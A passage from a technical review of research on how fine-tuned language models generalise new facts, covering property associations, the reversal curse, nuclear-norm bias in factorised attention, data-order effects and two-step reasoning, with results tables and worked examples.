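Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 400 of these terms and tested it on 400 others. Before fine-tuning, the model already gave the correct identifier for 21 of the others. Over 20 passes through the training data, it gave the correct identifier for 22 of the remaining 379, or 5.8%. This figure is generous because it counts every term the model got right after any pass, even if it got that term wrong later.

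Most of the 22 were probably not transfer from the trained terms. Before fine-tuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had asked the model for each identifier 50 times, sampling its answers at random. They counted a term as *latent knowledge* if at least one of the 50 answers was correct. About 40 of the 379 terms met this test. After adjusting for how common the terms and identifiers were, these terms became correct at roughly 14 times the rate of the others, which almost never did. The estimate is rough because there were so few successes, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 43.

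Fine-tuning seems mainly to have brought out associations that the model already had but that were too weak to determine its output. Training it to produce identifiers of any kind might have been enough to do that. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on identifiers from a different vocabulary would help to settle this.

The two experiments turned out so differently because they differed in how many arbitrary pairings the model had to learn. If 100 places lie on five continents, the model needs to learn only five pairings of a continent with an animal, and the training data repeats each one for several places. If 100 terms have unique identifiers, it has to learn 100 pairings. Learning 50 of them teaches it the general format of an identifier and rules out 50 candidates, but doesn't otherwise help it predict the rest. A model may well represent "nucleus" and "mitochondrion" as similar,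 since both are parts of a cell, but that similarity doesn't determine the digits in their identifiers.

Genes allow a closer comparison because each has both a unique number and a short symbol that usually resembles its name. The gene for "tumor protein p53" has the number HGNC:11998 and the symbol TP53. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs of each kind and tested it on 600 others. They did the same with Gene Ontology terms. These are percentages of all the pairs in each group:

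| Task | Trained pairs that became correct | Untrained pairs correct beforehand | Untrained pairs that became correct | Untrained pairs that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology term to identifier | 42.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Gene name to number | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gene name to symbol | 19.5 | 83.5 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Gene symbol to name | 50.5 | 48.9 | 24.7 | 3.7 |

The gene numbers are a weak test of transfer because the model barely learned the ones it trained on. The Gene Ontology result is more informative because the model learned over 40% of its training pairs. On untrained pairs, its gains and losses cancelled out. With gene symbols, in both directions, the model corrected about half of the untrained pairs it had previously got wrong.

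Every gene symbol is unique, so transfer doesn't strictly require shared labels, but it does require something that carries over from one pair to the next. For symbols, this could be the way they abbreviate names. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning, because the model's vectors for symbols are closer than its vectors for numbers to those for the matching names, though they describe the gap as modest. Frequency is another plausible reason. In their sample, a gene's symbol appeared about 9,300 times on average in a large collection of biomedical papers, while its number appeared about once, so the model may have had latent knowledge of many symbols before fine-tuning.

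## Learning that one property goes with another, and applying it to new people

In the relabelling experiment, a model had to work out that the new labels followed continents. The experiment with Raul, the invented Parisian, teaches a link between two properties more directly. Its training data leave out Raul's language but state both properties for some of the other people.

### Real and arbitrary pairings

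Huang and colleagues used 100 invented names and, in each experiment, five pairs of properties, such as five cities and their languages. They assigned 20 people to each pair. For each pair, they included the first property of all 20 people in the training data but the second property of only four, then tested the model on the second property of the other 16.

Only one of the five datasets used a real link, between cities and the languages spoken there. Another kept the same cities and languages but shuffled the pairs, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin and people in Tokyo spoke Marathi. The other three linked country of birth to a programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to a kind of music.

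They fine-tuned five models with ordinary cross-entropy. For each test person, they ranked ten candidates (the five first properties and the five second ones) by probability and recorded the position of the correct one, counting from 0. A model that ranked the candidates at random would average 4.5. A model that had learned only that a language follows "speaks" would rank the five languages first, in random order, and average 2.

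| Model | City and real language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

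The real link carried over almost perfectly. Of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings, 17 were better than the guessing score of 2, but only 10 were below 1, and a few were so close to 2 that the model may have learned little more than which kind of answer to give. These scores also somewhat overstate performance, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and dataset and reported the one with the best test result.

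The arbitrary pairings are still better evidence that a model can learn a link from examples, because it could have learned the link between Paris and French during pretraining, but not an invented link between a country and a programming language.

A larger test used 500 real names from PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The training data included both properties for half the people. Guessing among the sports at random would give an average score of 4.5, and the five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama's average of 2.29 has a standard error of 4.26, which is impossible for three runs whose scores can't be negative, so that result is best ignored.

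### Why true and false conclusions can share a mechanism

The training data have the same form in all five columns of results, though Huang and colleagues call the first generalisation and the other four hallucination. Replacing "speaks French" with "codes in Java" turns the data for a real link into the data for an arbitrary one. Everyone in the data who has both properties fits the pattern, so extending it to Raul is a reasonable induction either way. "Raul codes in Java" is a hallucination only because living in Paris has no connection with Java in the real world, and the model can't learn that from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining can favour the real link, which is probably why models extended it more reliably.

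Even the real link between living in Paris and speaking French has exceptions, since Raul may have moved there last month and not speak French yet. Mehri and Schütze call the inference that he speaks French statistical generalisation, not entailment.

### A one-layer model that extends the pattern

To find out why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a model with a single layer of *attention*, the operation that passes information between words. It has no pretraining, and every name and answer is a bare symbol. If the layer attends equally to the person s and the relation r (such as "speaks"), the score for an answer a is

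score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

W is a grid of numbers with a row for each answer and a column for each person and relation. In the *factorised* version of the model, W is the product of two separately trained matrices, called the output and value matrices:

W = W_O W_Vᵀ

When W is the product of two matrices, each entry W(a, s) is the inner product of a vector for the answer and a vector for the person. In the merged version, every entry of W is a separate adjustable number. Theorists often merge the two matrices to simplify their proofs, since both versions can represent the same answers if the vectors are long enough.

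Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people and 20 pairs of properties, with one person in four having both properties. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. The factorised version reached a loss of zero on the missing properties, but the merged version failed to generalise to them.

The merged version fails because training on other people never adjusts Raul's column. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" raises the entry for Paris in his column and lowers the entries for all the languages equally. No training example raises his entry for French above his entry for Japanese, so the model gives every language the same probability. Huang and colleagues proved that this holds however long training continues, if the entries for all answers start out equal.

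The factorised version uses the same answer vectors for every person. Training on Alice, who lives in Paris and speaks French, pulls the vectors for "Paris" and "French" towards hers, and therefore towards each other. Training on Raul's city pulls his vector towards "Paris", which also brings it closer to "French". The model represents Raul much as it represents the other Parisians, without looking up his city and then the city's language, so in this model applying the rule is the same as relying on resemblance.

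### A worked example with three people

Sharing vectors makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because long vectors have room to store each person's city and language separately. The solution the model learns depends on a bias built into gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

Suppose there are only two cities and two languages, so two numbers are enough to describe each person. The city number is positive for Paris and negative for Tokyo, and the language number is positive for French and negative for Japanese. Training requires the number for each stated fact to have the right sign and a size of at least 1. Alice and Bob are the training people, and x is the unknown number for Raul's language.

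| | Alice | Bob | Raul |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | −1 | x |

Every value of x fits the training data. Of all the grids that fit, the merged version tends towards the one with the smallest *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorised version tends towards a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. This sum tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole grid. For the three people, the norms are

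Frobenius norm = √(5 + x²)

nuclear norm = √(5 + x² + 2√2 |1 − x|)

| x | Raul's language | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Japanese | 2.45 | 3.41 |
| 0 | Undecided | 2.24 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | French, weakly | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| 1 | French | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2 | French, strongly | 3.00 | 3.44 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, which leaves Raul's language undecided. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where the model is as confident about Raul's language as about Alice's. The two rows are then identical and the grid has *rank* 1, meaning that a single pattern with one number per person (1, −1, 1) generates both the city and the language rows. If the second row recorded programming languages, with Java as 1 and Python as −1, the arithmetic would be the same and the model would predict that Raul codes in Java.

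For the full problem, Huang and colleagues calculated how far the correct answer leads any wrong one for a test person, on a scale where training answers lead by at least 1. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the lead is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per pair with both properties and m_test the number with only the first. Four and 16 give a lead of at least 0.5. Adding more people like Raul can weaken this guarantee, but it stays above zero as long as one person has both properties. This fits the finding that four examples per pair were enough for large models.

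*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) had already reported that gradient descent on a product of matrices tends to find solutions with a small nuclear norm, even when many others fit the data perfectly. But *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) shows that no norm describes this tendency in every case, and suggests that gradient descent may instead be minimising rank. In the three-person example, minimising the nuclear norm and minimising rank both give x = 1, the only value that gives rank 1.

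Huang and colleagues' proof for the factorised version also has gaps. It assumes fixed attention, and it shows only that training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. They conjecture that this point does have the smallest norm. Real language models keep their output and value matrices separate, as the factorised version does, but they also have many layers and start fine-tuning from pretrained weights. The theory shows that a very simple model can extend a pairing from one example, which makes it less surprising that large models do.

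### Confident answers about strangers

The merged version never generalises, but this is easy to detect because it spreads its probability evenly over the languages. A model that does generalise may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

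Several standard methods for detecting false answers, including measures of the model's uncertainty and classifiers trained on its internal vectors, worked well at ρ = 0, but most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people missing from the training data. The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models gave that answer about new strangers, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. The models also got worse at recalling people they had trained on.

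They support this with a proof that, in a simplified learning problem, any method that generalises well must pick up such correlations. A method that only memorises its training examples makes false answers trivial to detect, but it is almost useless on new cases. A developer therefore can't remove the false inferences just by making a model less likely to extend patterns, because that would remove the true ones too.

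### Which parts store a fact and which draw its consequences

In a model with many layers, one part can retrieve a person's city and a later part can retrieve that city's language. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for these parts in OLMo 7B. They fine-tuned it on the home cities of 20 people with invented names, without mentioning any languages, and then asked which language people in each person's city speak. The correct language always ranked first among 20 candidates, where guessing would give an average rank of 9.5. The model had already learned each city's language in pretraining, so it only had to learn each person's city from fine-tuning.

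In a second dataset, the model needed the new fact at the last step of the inference instead of the first. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The model had to use its existing knowledge to get from the temple to Tokyo before it could use the new fact.

Feng and colleagues distinguish three roles that a component of the model can play, where a component is an attention head or a feed-forward block at a given layer and word:

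- *Informative components* store the new fact in their changed weights.
- *Upstream components* process the prompt so that it activates the stored fact.
- *Downstream components* turn the retrieved fact into the answer.

To identify an informative component C, they considered what would happen if it alone received its fine-tuned weights while the rest of the model kept its original ones:

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

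Here R is the log-probability of the correct answer, W_C the component's original weights and W′_C its fine-tuned ones. For a downstream component, they kept the original weights but supplied the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. An upstream component is one whose removal does more harm when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. Testing every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

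For facts about where people live, the informative components were mainly feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, active while the model processed the person's name. The downstream components were in the late layers, at the last word of the prompt. For facts about mayors, the late layers held the useful information instead.

Feng and colleagues then tested this by freezing some of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning. These are average ranks, with 0 the best possible:

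| Frozen layers | Home city | Language of that city | Mayor of a named city | Mayor of the city with a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the stated facts perfectly no matter where it had to store them, but it inferred their consequences only when they were stored where the rest of the inference could use them. Two models can therefore score identically on their training facts and differ greatly in what they infer about the same people. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which moves selected fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model, also finds two routes for retrieving a new fact, one at the words that name the entity and one at the last word before the answer. Either route is enough in some cases, but the model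 needs both in others.

### Why the order of the data matters

A model that can infer a person's language from their city must have learned to use stored facts this way. Feng and colleagues propose that this happens when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. If it has stored that John lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the fact that he speaks Japanese, it can lower its loss by linking Japanese to Tokyo instead of memorising a separate fact about John. If it is trained on the language first, it has no stored city to link it to.

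They tested this with a rule that OLMo 7B could not have learned in pretraining. They paired 20 cities with 20 animals at random and used two made-up verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the city sentences for 20 new people, and tested whether it could supply the new people's animals.

The model did this much better when its original training put the city sentences first, or mixed the two kinds, than when it put the animal sentences first. It had learned the original 80 people's cities and animals in all three cases, so the difference came from the order alone. Even with the animals first, it did somewhat better than chance on the new people, and Feng and colleagues suspect a further mechanism that they have not identified. This could be shared vectors like those in the one-layer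 model, which could link "Tokyo" and "tiger" in either order, but neither study tests this.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took the model that had learned the cities first and calculated how its weights changed while it learned the animals. They then trained a fresh copy on different cities for the same 80 people and added that change to its weights. The copy should output each person's old animal if the change encoded facts about people, or the animal that matches the new city if it encoded the link from cities to animals.

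| Copy trained on the new cities | Rank of the animal for the new city | Rank of the old animal |
|---|---|---|
| With nothing added | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the change from learning animals after cities | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the change from learning animals alone | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The change learned after the cities mostly stored the link between city and animal, along with some memorised animals, whereas the change from learning the animals alone stored little besides memorised animals. This is unusually direct evidence that fine-tuning can store something like a rule, because the link worked with facts that the model had not used to learn it. However, the link covers only 20 specific city–animal pairs, so the result does not show what would happen with a city outside the list.

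The effects depend heavily on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo learned the original facts as well as it did at 0.000003 but was much worse at inferring their consequences. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same patterns more weakly, and in some settings the order of the data made little difference. A single failed fine-tuning run is therefore poor evidence that a model can't generalise from a fact.

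### Sports teams and political beliefs

A model might also extend an association that its fine-tuning data never mention and that doesn't follow from any fact. Americans associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics, but supporting a Southern team doesn't make someone a conservative. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether a model fine-tuned to prefer certain teams would extend this association to its own political views.

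Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 answers from the South and the other on 98 from coastal states. Each copy then answered nine political questions, chosen in advance, on an agreement scale from 0 to 9. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

That didn't happen. The two copies gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. Training did change their answers considerably. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the copies spread theirs more widely. Both often rated the immigration enforcement agency ICE 0, where the original rated it 5, and occasionally rated their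 support for gay marriage 1 instead of 9.

The coastal copy's answers moved in much the same way as the Southern copy's, so the Southern copy's lower support for gay marriage is not evidence that the association carried over. Terry suggests that both copies may have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually responds that it has none. They may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, their answers were sometimes contradictory or nonsensical, more often for the coastal copy.

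The result doesn't show that models never extend such associations. Terry tested one model with one set of training settings, and doesn't say whether the coastal data left out Southern states with a coastline, such as Florida. Any overlap would make the two copies more alike. The task also differs from Huang and colleagues', whose training data included four people with both properties for every pair. Terry's fine-tuning data contained no political opinions, so the model would have had to supply the whole link from pretraining.

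## Inverse, symmetric and two-step rules

A model can guess Raul's language by treating him like the other Parisians, because they all speak the same one. This helps much less with naming Raul's wife, because other Parisians have different wives and the model can infer little from the question except that the answer is a name. A model that guesses among 1,000 equally likely names will be right 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test.

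Rules that lead to a particular entity are therefore a better test of whether a model has learned structure. The BeliefBank rules link two properties of one entity, whereas these link two or three entities:

| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | If r(A, B), then s(B, A) | If Alice's husband is Bob, Bob's wife is Alice |
| Symmetric | If r(A, B), then r(B, A) | If Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice |
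| Two-step | If r(A, B) and s(B, C), then t(A, C) | If Alice's husband is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, Alice's mother-in-law is Carol |

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names doesn't always produce a valid conclusion. "Alice admires Bob" doesn't imply that Bob admires Alice, so a model that concludes he does is wrongly treating "admires" as symmetric.

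### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For 30 facts, every training sentence gave the name before the description. For another 30, every sentence gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

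| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

If the name had always come before the description in training, models given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. But they could reverse the same kind of fact when it was in the prompt.

The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, as separate documents. Berglund and colleagues hoped that these *auxiliary pairs* would teach the model that such facts can be reversed, but they didn't help with the other facts. The same idea failed at a larger scale. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y" for 1,100 questions, and for 1,000 of these the training data also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining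 100, the models scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to chance. When the instructions put the question before the answer, the models scored above 80%.

Auxiliary pairs can even mislead a model. Lampinen and colleagues gave fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash a description from the same dataset and asked it to pick the matching name from four options. It did far worse than the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because of the auxiliary pairs. The model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, and those were the names of the celebrities in the auxiliary pairs. It had learned which names are typical answers, a form of property-only guessing.

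### Thousands of examples of the rule

Thirty examples may be too few to teach a rule, so later experiments used far more. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on number sequences that stood for sentences such as "John kicks a ball" and "a ball is kicked by John". They drew the people and the objects from separate sets of 10,000 numbers. The training data included every fact in the forward direction and half of them in reverse. The model scored 0 on the reversed versions of the other half.

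Adding a copy of every fact with its words in reverse order, as in "a bottle kicks Mary", raised the score to 100. But the training data then contained every object followed by the right person, so the model no longer had to infer that link. Adding reversed copies of only half the facts left the score on the other half at 0.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave a model even more evidence for the rule. Their data had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which made 40,000 sentences. They left out the reverse of just 200 facts. A model trained to predict the next word still scored near 0% on those 200 reversed facts.

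Two kinds of *masked* training, which hides words for the model to fill in, did much better on the same test, with accuracies of 100% and 99.5%. But hiding "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to produce Alice from Bob, which is what the test requires, so these scores don't show that the models learned a rule. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to 0%. They also found that the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models stored them as two separate facts.

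### Why training leaves the reverse direction unchanged

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure with a one-layer model. The model keeps a grid of scores, Y, with a row for each entity in the prompt and a column for each possible next word. After "Alice's husband is", its probability for Bob is

P(Bob) = exp(Y(Alice, Bob)) / Σ exp(Y(Alice, w))

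where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Y(Alice, Bob). The question about Bob's wife depends on Y(Bob, Alice), which is in a different row, and no training sentence about Alice changes that row. If the scores start at zero, the model gives Alice a probability of at most one in M, where M is the number of words in the vocabulary. Training on another couple in both directions changes only that couple's rows. The merged one-layer model failed to learn Raul's language for a similar reason.

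The proof is limited because the formula contains no term for the relation. This model's answer depends only on the entity in the prompt, so it could not represent "wife" as the inverse of "husband" even if training favoured doing so. An experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues with a 24-layer model is stronger evidence. They trained the model on 140 pairs in both directions and another 60 in only one direction, and it did no better than random guessing on the missing directions.

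### Turning a reversal into a shared property

Unlike the merged model, the factorised one-layer model learned Raul's language. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that such a model still fails at reversal when trained only on forward facts, but succeeds if the training data also include statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

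A simplified version of the argument leaves out the relation's own contribution to the score. The grid below shows how strongly each name in the prompt supports each answer:

| Answer | Alice in the prompt | Bob in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact requires the 1 at the bottom left, and the identity statements require the other two. Nothing in training determines x, the support for Alice when the prompt mentions Bob. As in the example with Raul, gradient descent tends towards the grid with the smallest nuclear norm, which here is

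√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

The norm is 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the model learns the reverse. Without the identity statements, only the forward entry has to be 1, so the norm is smallest when all the other entries, including x, are zero.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 100 randomly matched couples. Training only on forward facts, such as that Alice's husband is Bob, gave 0% accuracy on reverse questions, such as who Bob's wife is. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help in practice, but adding sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised accuracy to about 50%, even though no training sentence put Bob before Alice.

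The wording matters because it turns the reversal into the same problem as Raul's language. "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and is married to Alice. Bob has the same name, so the model infers that he is also married to Alice. Resemblance can therefore produce a reversal if researchers write the training data to create that resemblance.

The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit). The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Still, Nwadike and colleagues went too far in concluding that next-word training cannot produce reversal even with examples.

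### Missing logic or the wrong order

A model may fail a reversal question because it hasn't learned how two relations are connected, or because it can't recall a fact when the names come in the opposite order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues separated these possibilities in their experiments with invented families. If the training text states that A is the father of B, a researcher can ask four questions:

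| Question | Answer | Needs the father–son rule? | Same order as in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | No | Yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | No |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Yes |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Yes | No |

Accuracy was far lower on questions that reversed the order, whether or not they required the rule. The same gap appeared for friendship, even though "friend" has no separate inverse word to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. The gap was also nearly absent for recall of family facts in a *diffusion* language model, which doesn't have to generate text from left to right.

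Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that order is the main cause of reversal failures. The clearest support comes from failures on "Who is the father of B?", a question that requires no inference. The reversal curse is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the rule.

It's less certain that their models learned the rule. The high scores on missing facts came only from questions that kept the trained order. If the text links A to just one other person, a model can answer "Who is the son of A?" by naming that person, without knowing what "son" means. Giving A a friend as well as a son, and asking about each, would rule this out.

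### Rules applied to new names in the prompt

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested the rule without stored facts by giving models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names absent from training. Each name combined three parts from pools of 100 invented words, so a new name was a new combination of familiar parts.

The training text came from *graphs*, small sets of linked facts about invented people. With each graph worded in ten different ways, a 12-layer model's accuracy on these sentences rose sharply beyond about 2,000 graphs, from almost zero to more than 95%. When the prompt ended in a question instead, accuracy rose sharply only after about 20,000 graphs and reached about 85%.

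Varied wording mattered as well as the number of graphs. These are the percentages of correct completions for new names after training on 10,000 graphs:

| Versions of each graph | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

Each extra version also adds text, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But it shows that 10,000 examples of a rule can be far too few if each appears in only one wording.

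By 200,000 graphs, accuracy at inferring missing facts about people in the training text had fallen below 5%. Adding layers improved accuracy substantially, which supports Zhu, Liu and colleagues' view that the models had too many names to memorise. Inferring these facts also takes more layers than completing sentences about new names. A two-layer model correctly completed up to about 85% of those sentences, but its accuracy on the missing facts stayed near zero however much data it had.

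GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model from 2019, also needed a great deal of further training. It completed 6% of the inverse sentences correctly before that training, was still below 40% after 30,000 graphs, and reached 99% after 50,000. A two-step rule, that the father of someone's father is their grandfather, was harder to learn. A model trained from scratch stayed near 0% on it with 50,000 graphs and reached 47.6% with 100,000.

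Zhu, Liu and colleagues warn that models might solve these prompts by shallow matching. "A is the father of B. B is the son of" names only two people, and one is already the subject of the unfinished sentence, so a program that always supplies the other name would score 100% without using the meaning of "father". A stricter test would add an unrelated fact, such as "C is the father of D", as Misra and colleagues did when they put a wug and a dax in the same prompt. It could also include relations such as "admires", for which the other name would be wrong.

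### Adding inferences to the training data

Models are often better at drawing conclusions from a prompt than from facts they learned in fine-tuning, so Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to generate extra training data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it whole documents along with the rest of the dataset and asked it to write down what could be inferred. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data plus these inferences.

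Fine-tuning with the added inferences worked about as well on the celebrity test as putting the entire dataset in the prompt. It also helped with syllogisms, such as inferring "all troff are yomp" from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". Fine-tuning on the premises alone also beat chance on syllogisms, perhaps because simple word associations give the right answer for some of them. On the dataset of nonsense categories, fine-tuning with the added inferences often beat putting the documents in the prompt, though categories with only one stated fact remained difficult.

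The fine-tuned model could have made these gains without learning to reverse facts, because its training data now contained the reversed statements and it could recall them, just as a model can recall a consequent it was trained on as an ordinary label. The model that wrote the additional sentences had done the inference, with the premises in its prompt. This may be enough for a developer who only needs correct answers. To find out whether the fine-tuned model can apply the rule to other facts, a researcher would have to add inferences for some facts and test others, much as Berglund and colleagues did with their auxiliary pairs.

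Fine-tuning without added inferences did produce some correct reversals in the nonsense categories, more than guessing would. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may have used related facts. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" might connect eagles to birds through wings. That would be an association between properties, which wouldn't help with Raul's wife. They tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, so other models may differ.

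### Combining two facts in one pass

If Alice's husband is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model has to combine the two facts to name the mother of Alice's husband. It does this in *one pass* if it outputs "Carol" without writing "Bob" first. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved that their one-layer model can't do this after learning the two facts separately. It gives Carol a probability of at most one in M, the same limit as for a reversed fact.

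Deeper models can combine some facts but not others. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-step examples built from 95% of the facts. The model learned the other 5% only as single facts. The design follows Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of *grokked* transformers, which begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

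The table gives the results for new two-step questions. The last two columns are for models whose upper and lower layers share weights.

| Was the Alice–Bob fact in a two-step example? | Was the Bob–Carol fact in one? | Standard model | Shared layers, symbols | Shared layers, English sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial success, later still | 97% | 98% |
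| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard model therefore fails when the fact it needs for the last step never appeared in a two-step example, even though it can recall that fact on its own. Zhang and colleagues traced this to where the model stores facts. If Alice's husband is Bob, then given "the mother of Alice's husband", the lower layers produce a vector for Bob by about layer five, and the upper layers have to find Bob's mother. But when the model learns "Bob's mother is Carol" as a single fact, the lower layers already find Carol, and the upper layers only pass that answer to the output. The upper layers learn who Bob's mother is only if a two-step example requires it.

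Two interventions support this explanation. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially when the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal vectors instead of words as input. Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers also worked, because a fact the model stores for the first step is then available for the second. Scores were lower on the English sentences, which came from the public database Wikidata, suggesting that sharing weights doesn't remove the problem completely.

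The results fit those of Feng and colleagues, whose model used a new fact more reliably in the first step of an inference than in the last. The model still partly succeeded at the last step, even when fine-tuning could change every layer, so the complete failure of Zhang and colleagues' standard model may not extend to fine-tuned pretrained models.

One-pass reasoning can be hard even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and linked three other people to them by stating who was born in the same year as whom. When asked for the birth year of one of the linked people, none of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

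### Writing out the steps

Two-step questions become much easier if a model can write down the intermediate answer. Asked for the mother of Alice's husband, it can first write "Alice's husband is Bob". Bob's name is then in the text the model reads before producing the next word, so naming his mother, Carol, takes only one step, in the direction the model trained on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues' one-layer model recalls each of the two facts almost perfectly, so it can answer "Carol" this way, although it can't in one pass.

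Reversal doesn't break down so easily, because the missing step runs from Bob to Alice. A model could still use its forward knowledge to compare possible wives, as Nwadike and colleagues show with Bayes' rule:

P(Alice | Bob) ∝ P(Bob | Alice) × P(Alice)

The model can estimate both terms on the right, but it would have to do so for every woman who might be Bob's wife. It needs a short list of candidates, and Bob's name may not lead it to include the right woman.

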